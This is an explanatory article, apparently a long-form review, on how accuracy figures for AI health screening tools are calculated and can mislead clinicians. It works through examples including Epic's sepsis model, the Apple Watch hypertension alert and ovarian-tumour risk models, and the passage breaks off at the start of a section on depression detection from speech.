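# Accuracy claims in AI health screening, and what clinicians are told

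## What an accuracy figure does and does not say

AI health screening tools are programs that use data about a person, such as a scan, voice recording, hospital record or watch signal, to estimate whether that person has a particular condition or is about to develop it. Developers have built them for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), depression, cancers, irregular heartbeat and high blood pressure, among other conditions. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report that there are more than 600 models for predicting the course of covid-19 alone, and that very few prediction models of any kind reach routine clinical use.

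Almost every tool comes with an accuracy figure, such as "90% accurate" or "AUC 0.91". To get it, somebody ran the tool on patients whose condition they already knew, or thought they knew, and counted how often it was right. There are several ways to count, and they can give very different results for the same tool on the same patients. Most of them do not tell a doctor or nurse how likely it is that a patient flagged by the tool has the condition.

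### Screening and diagnosis

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms to find the few who may have a disease. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) contrasts it with early diagnosis, which begins with a person who already has a symptom. A screening programme tests thousands of people for each one whom an early diagnosis programme would examine. Even a good screening test can only suggest how likely disease is. CanCon, a European cancer-control project, says that a screening test "is not intended to be diagnostic" and that anyone with a suspicious result needs a referral.

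Of every 100 people who attend breast screening in England, the NHS calls back about 4 for more tests, and 1 of those 4 turns out to have cancer. Three in four callbacks are therefore false alarms. That rate is more acceptable than it sounds, because a callback leads to another mammogram, an ultrasound or a biopsy, and the other 96 people need nothing further for three years.

Hospital sepsis alerts are screening in a loose sense. Everyone on a ward is already ill, but the software checks every patient with little effort, and a clinician then looks at the ones it flags.

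### The basic measures

Most tools compute a score, often a probability, and flag a patient when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as an example, a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The estimate helps surgeons choose between a conservative and an advanced operation. The usual recommended threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient who has cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

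To evaluate a tool, researchers also need a reference label, the record or test that decides who really had the condition. The ADNEX test covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The prevalence, meaning the share of the group that has the condition, was therefore 49%. At the 10% threshold the model flagged 578 women, and four different percentages come out of that one result:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
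- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have it: 296 of 316, or 94%.

A surgeon with a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value (PPV), which is 72%. Sensitivity describes only people who turn out to have cancer, and the surgeon doesn't yet know whether this patient is one of them. Van Calster and colleagues explain that sensitivity and specificity work backward from the outcome, while predictive values work forward from the model's classification. For an unflagged patient, the useful figure is the negative predictive value (NPV).

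Research papers often lead with the AUC (area under the curve) rather than accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks people, not on any threshold, so it does not show whether the stated probabilities are correct. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, yet a woman almost certain to have cancer would then get a stated risk below 1% and advice against the advanced operation.

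Specialists disagree about whether it is misleading to judge a model on its overall AUC. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, in the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, say it is, because doing so treats every threshold as equally relevant, which physicians never do. Van Calster and colleagues reject that criticism on the grounds that the AUC properly measures ranking, though they accept that no AUC value makes a model "useful". The dispute hardly matters to a clinician with one patient, because nobody can work out that patient's chance of being ill from the AUC alone.

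### One tool, two groups of patients

A hypothetical tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on 10,000 patients. In the first scenario, half of them have the condition, as in many test sets, because researchers collect equal numbers of cases and non-cases. In the second, 3.3% have it, which is closer to the rate when everyone is screened.

| | 50% prevalence | 3.3% prevalence |
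|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 5,000 | 330 |
| True flags | 4,000 | 264 |
| Missed cases | 1,000 | 66 |
| False flags | 500 | 967 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 4,500 | 8,703 |
| PPV | 89% | 21% |
| NPV | 82% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.7% |

The tool is the same in both columns. A flag that meant an 89% chance of disease now means a 21% chance, because the 10% false alarm rate applies to 9,670 healthy people instead of 5,000, and there are far fewer true cases to set against the result. As a formula:

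PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Plain accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, rises from 85% to 89.7% even though the flags become much less trustworthy. A tool that flagged nobody would score 96.7% in the second group, because it would be right about every healthy person, yet it would miss all 330 cases. Van Calster and colleagues note that the rarer the condition, the more easily such a tool beats a real model. An NPV of 99% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a patient picked at random from that group already has a 96.7% chance of being well.

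Whether a PPV of 21% is bad depends on what happens after a flag. It is not far below the PPV of English breast screening, which is one in four, and a flagged patient's risk is still 21%, up from 3.3% before the flag. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, estimated that 40–50% of alerts for bleeding in the skull would be false among unselected emergency patients. It judged the burden manageable because an alert only brings a radiologist to the scan sooner. A PPV of 21% would be alarming if each flag led straight to treatment.

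At low prevalence, improving specificity usually raises the PPV more than improving sensitivity. In the 3.3% group, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV only from 21% to 25%, while raising specificity from 90% to 95% would lift it to 35%. The detector of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* shows the same pattern. On one collection of heart recordings, it caught 58.3% of cases with a specificity of 99.3%, which gives a PPV of 63% at a prevalence of 2%. On another, it caught 99.2% of cases with a specificity of 89.7%, which gives a PPV of about 16% at the same prevalence.

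The same arithmetic applies to Apple's high blood pressure alert, which the US regulator cleared in September 2025. In the validation study that Apple (2025) published, 1,863 people with no earlier diagnosis wore the watch and took their blood pressure at home twice a day for 30 days. The watch alerted 41.2% of those who had hypertension and gave no alert to 92.3% of those who did not. Researchers in Utah and Pennsylvania combined these rates with national survey data on how common undiagnosed hypertension is, and the University of Utah's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch's Ability* (2026) gives the results by age. Among adults under 30, 14% have the condition; an alert raises the chance to 47%, and no alert lowers it to 10%. Among people aged 60 and over, 45% have it; an alert raises the chance to 81%, and no alert lowers it to 34%, so an older user who gets no alert still has about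 a one in three chance of having high blood pressure. The PPV for all eligible adults together, 69% according to HealthDay's *Apple Watch May Not Identify All Individuals With Undiagnosed Hypertension*, is too high for the younger group and too low for the older one.

### Three ways a claim can mislead

An accuracy figure can be wrong. Even a correct figure may apply only to patients unlike the ones the clinician sees, or it may apply to the clinician's patients but not measure what the clinician wants to know.

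*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for appraising studies of prediction models, uses two headings: risk of bias, for systematic error in the performance estimate, and applicability, for whether the study fits the user's patients and purpose. The two parts of applicability are worth separating because a mismatch in patients requires a new test, while a mismatch in purpose can often be fixed with a different calculation on the same data.

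Wrong accuracy figures usually make a model look better than it is, although bias can run either way. One cause is data leakage, where information from the test set, or from the answer itself, reaches the model while its developers build or tune it. Another is overfitting, where the model learns chance patterns in the particular patients it trained on. This can inflate a figure without any dishonesty. Collins and colleagues showed the effect of overfitting using records of 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. They built models to predict death in hospital from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, plus ten columns of pure noise, and then scored each model on the same patients it had learned from. A model built on all the data had an AUC of 0.815, while models built on small samples had apparent AUCs from 0.7 to just under 1.

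When a test set is small, chance can also shift the accuracy figure. Apple reported a sensitivity of 41.2%, with a range of 37.2% to 45.3%. Cabitza and colleagues complain that medical AI papers usually give only single numbers, often to two or three decimal places, with no sign of how far off they might be.

External validation guards against accuracy figures that hold only for other patients. It means testing a finished model on patients from a place or population not used to build it. Randomly splitting one hospital's records into a building set and a test set is not external validation. Researchers often call the two sets independent, but Collins and colleagues reject that label because both come from the same source. Testing on later patients from the same hospital can show whether a model stays accurate over time, but it gives little evidence about how the model will perform at a different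 hospital.

The word "validated" also doesn't guarantee that a model works well. It means only that somebody tested the model, and the results may have been poor. Collins and colleagues call the word "arguably misleading" as a mark of quality, because performance varies between places and periods and no model can be valid everywhere and forever.

Using a test on new patients can change its sensitivity and specificity as well as its PPV. The 10,000-patient example held sensitivity and specificity fixed and changed only the prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why they can change. Most diseases vary in severity, and a test errs most often on people close to the cut-off. Severely ill hospital patients are easy to tell apart from healthy people, while a general population has more borderline cases.

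Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor considering a test for bacterial infection, in a practice where 10% of patients with coughs and colds have one. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. From those figures the doctor would calculate a positive predictive value (PPV) of 78%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the PPV 50%. Adjusting the first study's results for prevalence alone would therefore have left the doctor far too confident in the test. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or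 specificity.

Apple's study also found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60. The watch's age-group percentages match those calculated by applying its overall sensitivity and specificity to everyone. If sensitivity is also lower and specificity higher in people under 30, an alert in that group is probably correct more than 47% of the time, and the absence of an alert is slightly less reassuring than it seems.

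Other figures are correct but beside the point. Apple described the 41.2% of users with hypertension that its watch detects as "nearly half", but it would be equally fair to say that the watch misses most of them. Its paper also gives a specificity of 95.3% for people with normal blood pressure, 82.8% for those whose pressure is raised but below the cut-off, and 92.3% for the two groups together. None of these figures is the chance that a person who has just received an alert has hypertension.

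What an accuracy figure measures sometimes depends on the unit of counting. A hospital tool may score each patient many times a day, and evaluators can judge its accuracy once per stay or once per score. Much of the argument over the Epic sepsis model, an alert built into hospital record software, was about what should count as a correct prediction.

Published guidance does little to direct evaluators to the clinician's question. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, by López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, reviewed 46 frameworks for assessing medical AI. It found technical measures such as AUC, sensitivity and specificity in 31.8%, and measures such as predictive values or calibration in only 15.9%.

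### Overclaiming and miscalibration

The figures so far describe a tool as a whole, but many tools also estimate an individual patient's risk, for instance a 20% risk of sepsis. Calibration is the agreement between these estimates and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have the condition. A tool is miscalibrated when its estimates are too high or too low.

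Overclaiming is a fault in how people present figures about a tool. A vendor overclaims if it advertises the 89% PPV from a balanced test set to a hospital where the real PPV would be 21%. Miscalibration is a fault in the risk the tool reports for a patient, and it can occur even when everyone involved has been honest. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well, and its evaluators reported the results openly, but 23% more women had cancer than its probabilities implied. Overclaiming can also occur without miscalibration. A tool that only raises an alert gives no percentage that could be miscalibrated, but its vendor can still overclaim in a brochure.

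## Sepsis alerts and the choice of what counts as a correct prediction

Epic Systems is an American company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, and its sepsis model runs inside that software. The model uses each adult patient's record, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, in the emergency department and on the wards. When the score reaches a threshold, doctors and nurses who open the patient's chart see an alert. Epic recommends a starting threshold, but each hospital sets its own. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

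The Epic sepsis model produces almost 400 scores for a patient who stays for four days. To reduce them to one accuracy figure, a researcher has to decide which scores to use, how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct, and which entry in the record marks the start of sepsis. Research teams have made these choices differently, and their AUCs for the model range from 0.47 to 0.94.

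Epic has released two versions of its sepsis prediction model. Version 1 (2018) is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. Version 2 (2022) is a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

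### Version 1 and the clinicians' own orders

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own medical centre, and the AUC was 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert on nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. The model still caught only a third of the cases.

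Tests at other hospitals gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

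Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figure to the reference label. Epic's developers had counted every stay that a hospital billed as sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. They had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built on that label learns to predict when clinicians will act on a suspicion of sepsis. Singh thought Epic had measured something different from what hospitals and patients care about, though he did not accuse the company of a miscalculation.

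Version 1 made this worse by using antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so when the order raises the score, the resulting alert adds nothing new for the doctor. This is a form of data leakage, because the model's inputs include part of the answer it is meant to predict.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy depended on timing. They gave each of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, the highest score the model had issued up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. In the last row of the table, the cut-off is the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The alert threshold was a score of 6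 throughout.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order that suggests treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The 0.87 includes scores for patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis. The cut-off in the middle row is the usual one in published evaluations, but in 85% of the sepsis stays clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Much of the 0.62 therefore comes from scores that reached the chart after clinicians had begun to act. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that she suspects some of the model's input data unintentionally encode clinicians'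 suspicion of sepsis.

Reliance on clinicians' orders probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the AUC of Epic's model. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, because early in a stay there is less data and the task is harder. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so the earlier cut-off alone may account for more than half of Epic's loss. Whatever the cause, version 1 had no useful ability to pick out sepsis patients before their doctors did.

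The measured accuracy of a sepsis alert also depends on the time allowed between the alert and sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. Version 1 of the model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. If sepsis must follow within six hours, 550 alerts were correct and the positive predictive value (PPV) is 7.6%. If sepsis at any time in the stay counts, 2,253 were correct and the PPV is 31.4%. In half of those 2,253 stays, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Counting those late alerts as incorrect lowers the PPV to about 16%.

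### Version 2 at four health systems

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the pooled results by saying that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. For the current sepsis model, the spokesperson pointed to the validation by Wong and colleagues.

That study followed 227,091 hospital visits and stays at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each health system had tuned version 2 on its own past patients, and the researchers collected scores in real time from the day the model went live. They judged the scores against Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that combines suspected infection with organ failure. In records, suspected infection means clinicians ordered a body fluid culture and gave antibiotics,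 and organ failure means a rise of at least two points on a standard scale called SOFA.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUC, one result per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
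| PPV, one result per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC, every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| PPV, every score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Alerts per case caught within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

When each hospital stay counts as one result, the AUC ranges from 0.82 to 0.92, which supports the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic reported from its own three sites. Version 2 also performed better than version 1 on the same patients at every site. At a sensitivity of 60%, the PPV was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2.

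The thresholds carry over badly from one hospital to another. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases took a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's. A hospital can't know the right threshold without running the model on its own patients.

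Version 2's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, so Epic advises users to disregard those scores. The study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Since the 60% applies only to the remaining cases, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a patient can hardly meet Sepsis-3 within an hour unless a clinician has already ordered a culture, and an alert would then have added little.

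Wong and colleagues think performance differs between sites partly because the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops in hospital. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, compared with fewer than half at Michigan and Oregon. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system, Mass General Brigham in the Boston area, where the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most people in an emergency department are far from having sepsis and are easy to rank below those who are close to it, while nearly everyone in intensive care has alarming measurements. This is the spectrum effect that Usher-Smith and colleagues described.

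Version 2 largely avoids the main fault of version 1. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues saw no fall under Sepsis-3 when they kept only the scores from before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. A companion measure that depends on PPV rose at the same cut-off, so the result is at best mixed.

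An alert that comes before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria may still not be early. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases and marked when they would start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues measured a median warning of 3.4 hours before sepsis by their version of the same definition, which would be too late for most of these clinicians. However, clinicians reading a written case in a survey about sepsis may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward.

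### One result per stay, or one for every score

The table above gives Emory's PPV as both 25% and 4%, for the same model at the same threshold. The 25% comes from patient-level evaluation, which assesses the tool once per hospital stay. The 4% comes from prediction-level evaluation, which assesses every score the tool issues and here also counts an alert as correct only if sepsis occurs within four hours.

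Three hypothetical patients show how the gap arises. The software checks each patient hourly. Mr A develops sepsis on his second day. His score crosses the threshold at two checks on the first afternoon and at four checks in the eight hours before sepsis begins. Mrs B stays for eight days without sepsis, and her score crosses the threshold at 12 checks. Ms C goes home after four hours, and her score never crosses it.

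In a patient-level count, the model flagged two people, one of whom had sepsis, so the PPV is 50%. In a prediction-level count with an eight-hour horizon, it raised 18 flags, all of which the nurse on duty might have seen. Four were followed by sepsis within that time, so the PPV is 22%. The patient-level count reduces Mrs B's 12 false flags to one false positive. It leaves out Mr A's two premature flags because a patient who develops sepsis cannot be a false positive in that count.

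Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both counts on the same patients. They used 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, 1,049 of them (3.3%) with sepsis. Version 2 was running silently, so no clinician saw its scores. Any score of 25 or more counted as an alert.

The patient-level count used each sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62%, specificity was 87.6% and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

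For the prediction-level count, the researchers checked the predictions every hour, starting two hours after admission. Each time, they took a patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average AUC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

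The patient-level figure is higher partly because some false flags drop out of the count, and partly because many stays are short. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, and those with sepsis for 6.8 days. A patient who goes home within hours has only a few scores, and so few chances of a false alarm, yet counts as a full success for the model. The rule for choosing scores should work against the model, since it takes the highest score from the whole stay for patients without sepsis and from only eight hours for the others. But it has little effect because patients without sepsis stay so briefly.

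A deeper objection is that researchers can choose the right eight-hour window only if they know when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUC doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician faces, because its sensitivity and specificity are measured over different periods.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires so that staff don't get repeats. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell further, to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts block later ones, so a patient whose score jumps in the first hour may get no alert when sepsis actually approaches. Part of the fall may be an artefact, because the muted hours between a correct first alert and sepsis presumably count as misses even though staff have already been warned. When Wong and colleagues modelled eight hours of muting,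 the number of alerts fell substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

### The case for counting patients

There are good arguments for counting by patient. Kamran and colleagues used the highest score per stay because an alert fires the first time a score crosses the threshold, so the maximum shows whether any alert would have fired. A nurse who has examined a patient after one alert also already knows something about the patient's condition if another fires 15 minutes later. And some decisions are made once per stay. Wong and colleagues give the example of putting a patient on a sepsis watchlist. When they counted every score but accepted sepsis at any later point in the stay as a correct prediction, there were between four and eight alerts for each true one, which might be tolerable for a list that a team reviews at the start of a shift.

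Prediction-level figures also depend on the horizon, and a short horizon can count early warnings as errors. At Oregon the median correct alert came 10.3 hours before sepsis. With a four-hour horizon that alert is a false alarm, although ten hours' notice is better than three. Longer horizons raise the PPV and lower the AUC. At Emory the PPV rose from 4% at four hours to 14% over the whole stay, while the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. A hospital could choose the horizon that makes its results look better, just as it could choose the unit of counting. Tuttle and colleagues accept that neither method is definitive and want researchers to report both.

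Which figure a hospital needs depends on how it will use the score. The prediction-level PPV is the better guide for a pop-up that interrupts whoever opens the chart, and the patient-level PPV suits a watchlist. Whether either is high enough depends on how much harm a false alert does compared with a missed case, and on how long staff will keep reading alerts that are usually wrong.

Local tuning may explain some of the poor result at Tufts, where the researchers tested the "global" model as Epic supplies it. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 past visits in their own health system and tested it silently on 198,494 later ones. Their patient-level AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.86 at Tufts. Their prediction-level AUC with an eight-hour horizon was 0.84, compared with 0.62 at Tufts. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of 0.03 on one measure and 0.22 on the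 other.

The averaging method probably accounts for part of the larger gap. Sepsis is most common, and scores are highest, in the first hours of a stay. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the threshold, compared with no more than 2.9% later. An AUC calculated from all scores together therefore rises when a model ranks new arrivals above patients on their fifth day. The hour-by-hour method removes this effect by comparing only patients who have been in hospital equally long. None of the three research teams ran tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so how much tuning contributed is still a guess.

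Tuning also affects which validation results are relevant to a hospital. Dutta and colleagues, like Wong and colleagues, tested a model on later patients from hospitals whose data had helped to train it. This isn't strictly external validation, but it is the more relevant test for a hospital that plans to tune the model itself. The results are of little use to a hospital that turns the model on without tuning it, for which the Tufts figures are a closer guide.

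### When the alert helps to write the label

Every study of version 2 described here used Sepsis-3, which counts a patient as a case only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. This is a weakness in the label even when the alert is silent. Once clinicians can see the alert, the label can also become circular, because the alert may prompt the orders needed to count its prediction as correct.

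Suppose a ward patient's kidneys are failing for reasons unrelated to infection, and the model issues a high score. The doctor sees the alert and, to be safe, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. The record now contains a culture, antibiotics and organ failure, so the patient meets Sepsis-3 and the alert counts as correct. If the doctor had dismissed the alert, it would have counted as a false alarm. A patient who has sepsis but is never treated isn't counted as a case, so an alert on that patient also counts as a false alarm.

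The bias can also make a model look less accurate than it is. When an alert leads to antibiotics early enough to prevent organ failure, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert is counted as a false alarm even though it helped. Accuracy figures from a live alert combine these effects, and nobody can separate them from the records alone.

Ostermayer and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the Houston data, where the alert was live throughout and may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics. With version 1, those antibiotics could in turn raise the score. Wong and colleagues also studied a live alert, but they note that the rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, and that all four sites had already been using version 1 alerts, so only the model triggering them changed. This makes it unlikely that version 2 added many recorded cases of sepsis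 by prompting cultures and antibiotics. It doesn't rule out that version 1 had been doing so for years, because the earlier rate would then include those cases too.

The silent studies at Tufts and Mass General Brigham are better evidence on this point. Nobody saw the version 2 scores, so the scores could not have prompted any orders. The patient-level AUCs were 0.86 and 0.89, within the range that Wong and colleagues found, so circular labels probably don't explain much of how well version 2 ranks patients.

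The choice of sepsis definition affects a model's results even when the model sends no alerts. Dutta and colleagues scored the same silent model against three common definitions. Sepsis-3 is the usual one in research, SEP-1 is the basis for the quality reports that US hospitals must file, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis nationally.

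| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | Patient-level AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gives the highest AUC, but its PPV is well below that of Sepsis-3, largely because it recognises fewer than half as many cases. A vendor could quote an AUC of 0.94 and a critic a PPV of 5.9% for the same scores. The PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold under any definition. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that 60% would be a reasonable balance between catching cases and wearing out staff.

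### Whether sepsis alerts help patients

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether its alerts help patients, because doctors may have already acted when an accurate alert arrives, and a few timely alerts could save lives even if the model has a low PPV. The only way to find out is to compare patient outcomes. In *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of alerts in emergency care, only three of the 11 studies looked at outcomes as well as diagnostic accuracy.

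The largest study concerned TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the version used in the hospitals waits for a sign of organ failure before it alerts, a change clinicians asked for. Across 469,419 visits, it issued 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of those evaluated turned out to be sepsis. That is well above the 13% to 26% that version 2 of Epic's model reached per stay at the four health systems, and somewhat above version 1's 31.4% in Houston, though the comparison favors TREWS because waiting for organ failure means that half of the definition of sepsis is already met when it alerts.

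The outcome study of TREWS covered more than 590,000 visits at several hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial, but it was a cohort study without random assignment. Clinicians may respond faster when the case is clear, when the ward is quiet or when the patient seems likely to benefit, and each of these could lower mortality regardless of the software. The comparison also leaves out patients who had no alert system. The study is decent evidence that a prompt response is associated with better survival, but weaker evidence that TREWS caused the improvement.

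A before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a deep learning alert developed at the University of California San Diego, compared patients treated before the hospital switched on the alert with patients treated afterwards. Studies of this kind can't separate the alert's effect from that of other changes over the same period, such as new staff, new guidelines or a sepsis campaign. Across the three outcome studies in the review, alerts were associated with better treatment, and in two of them with significant benefits for patients.

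In before-and-after studies of sepsis, the death rate can also fall because a campaign to improve sepsis care makes staff notice and record milder cases, even if no more patients survive. The evidence for Epic's version 1 has this weakness. One hospital, which identified sepsis from billing codes, reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after it introduced an alert that used the model. Dutta and colleagues consider the result highly prone to bias. When Kamran and colleagues published their results on version 1, Becker's Hospital Review carried Epic's reply that other organisations had documented a positive effect on patients. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model.

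In the review's third outcome study, a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, researchers assigned groups of patients to either a machine-learning alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% without it. At three hours the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. Random assignment makes this the most convincing evidence from the three studies that an alert changes what clinicians do, though the change was modest. How many lives the alert saves depends on how much earlier antibiotics help the extra eight or so patients in every hundred who received them within an hour.

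## Depression detection and the independence of test data

Doctors diagnose depression by asking questions, as no laboratory test detects it, and patients can report their symptoms on a short questionnaire. Researchers and companies have also tried to detect depression from how people talk, what they say and how their faces move, and some have published accuracy figures above 90%. Most of those figures come from small collections of recordings, where a model can easily learn information about the people it will be tested on. Accuracy usually falls a lot when researchers keep the training and test groups separate, or test the model at another clinic.

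### From a recording to a prediction

Depression can slow a person's movements, including the small ones that produce speech. Researchers therefore look for longer pauses, a flatter pitch and a weaker or less steady voice. A typical tool records someone talking, computes dozens or hundreds of measurements from the sound, and passes them to a classifier. This is a program trained on earlier recordings to identify which combinations of measurements go with depression.

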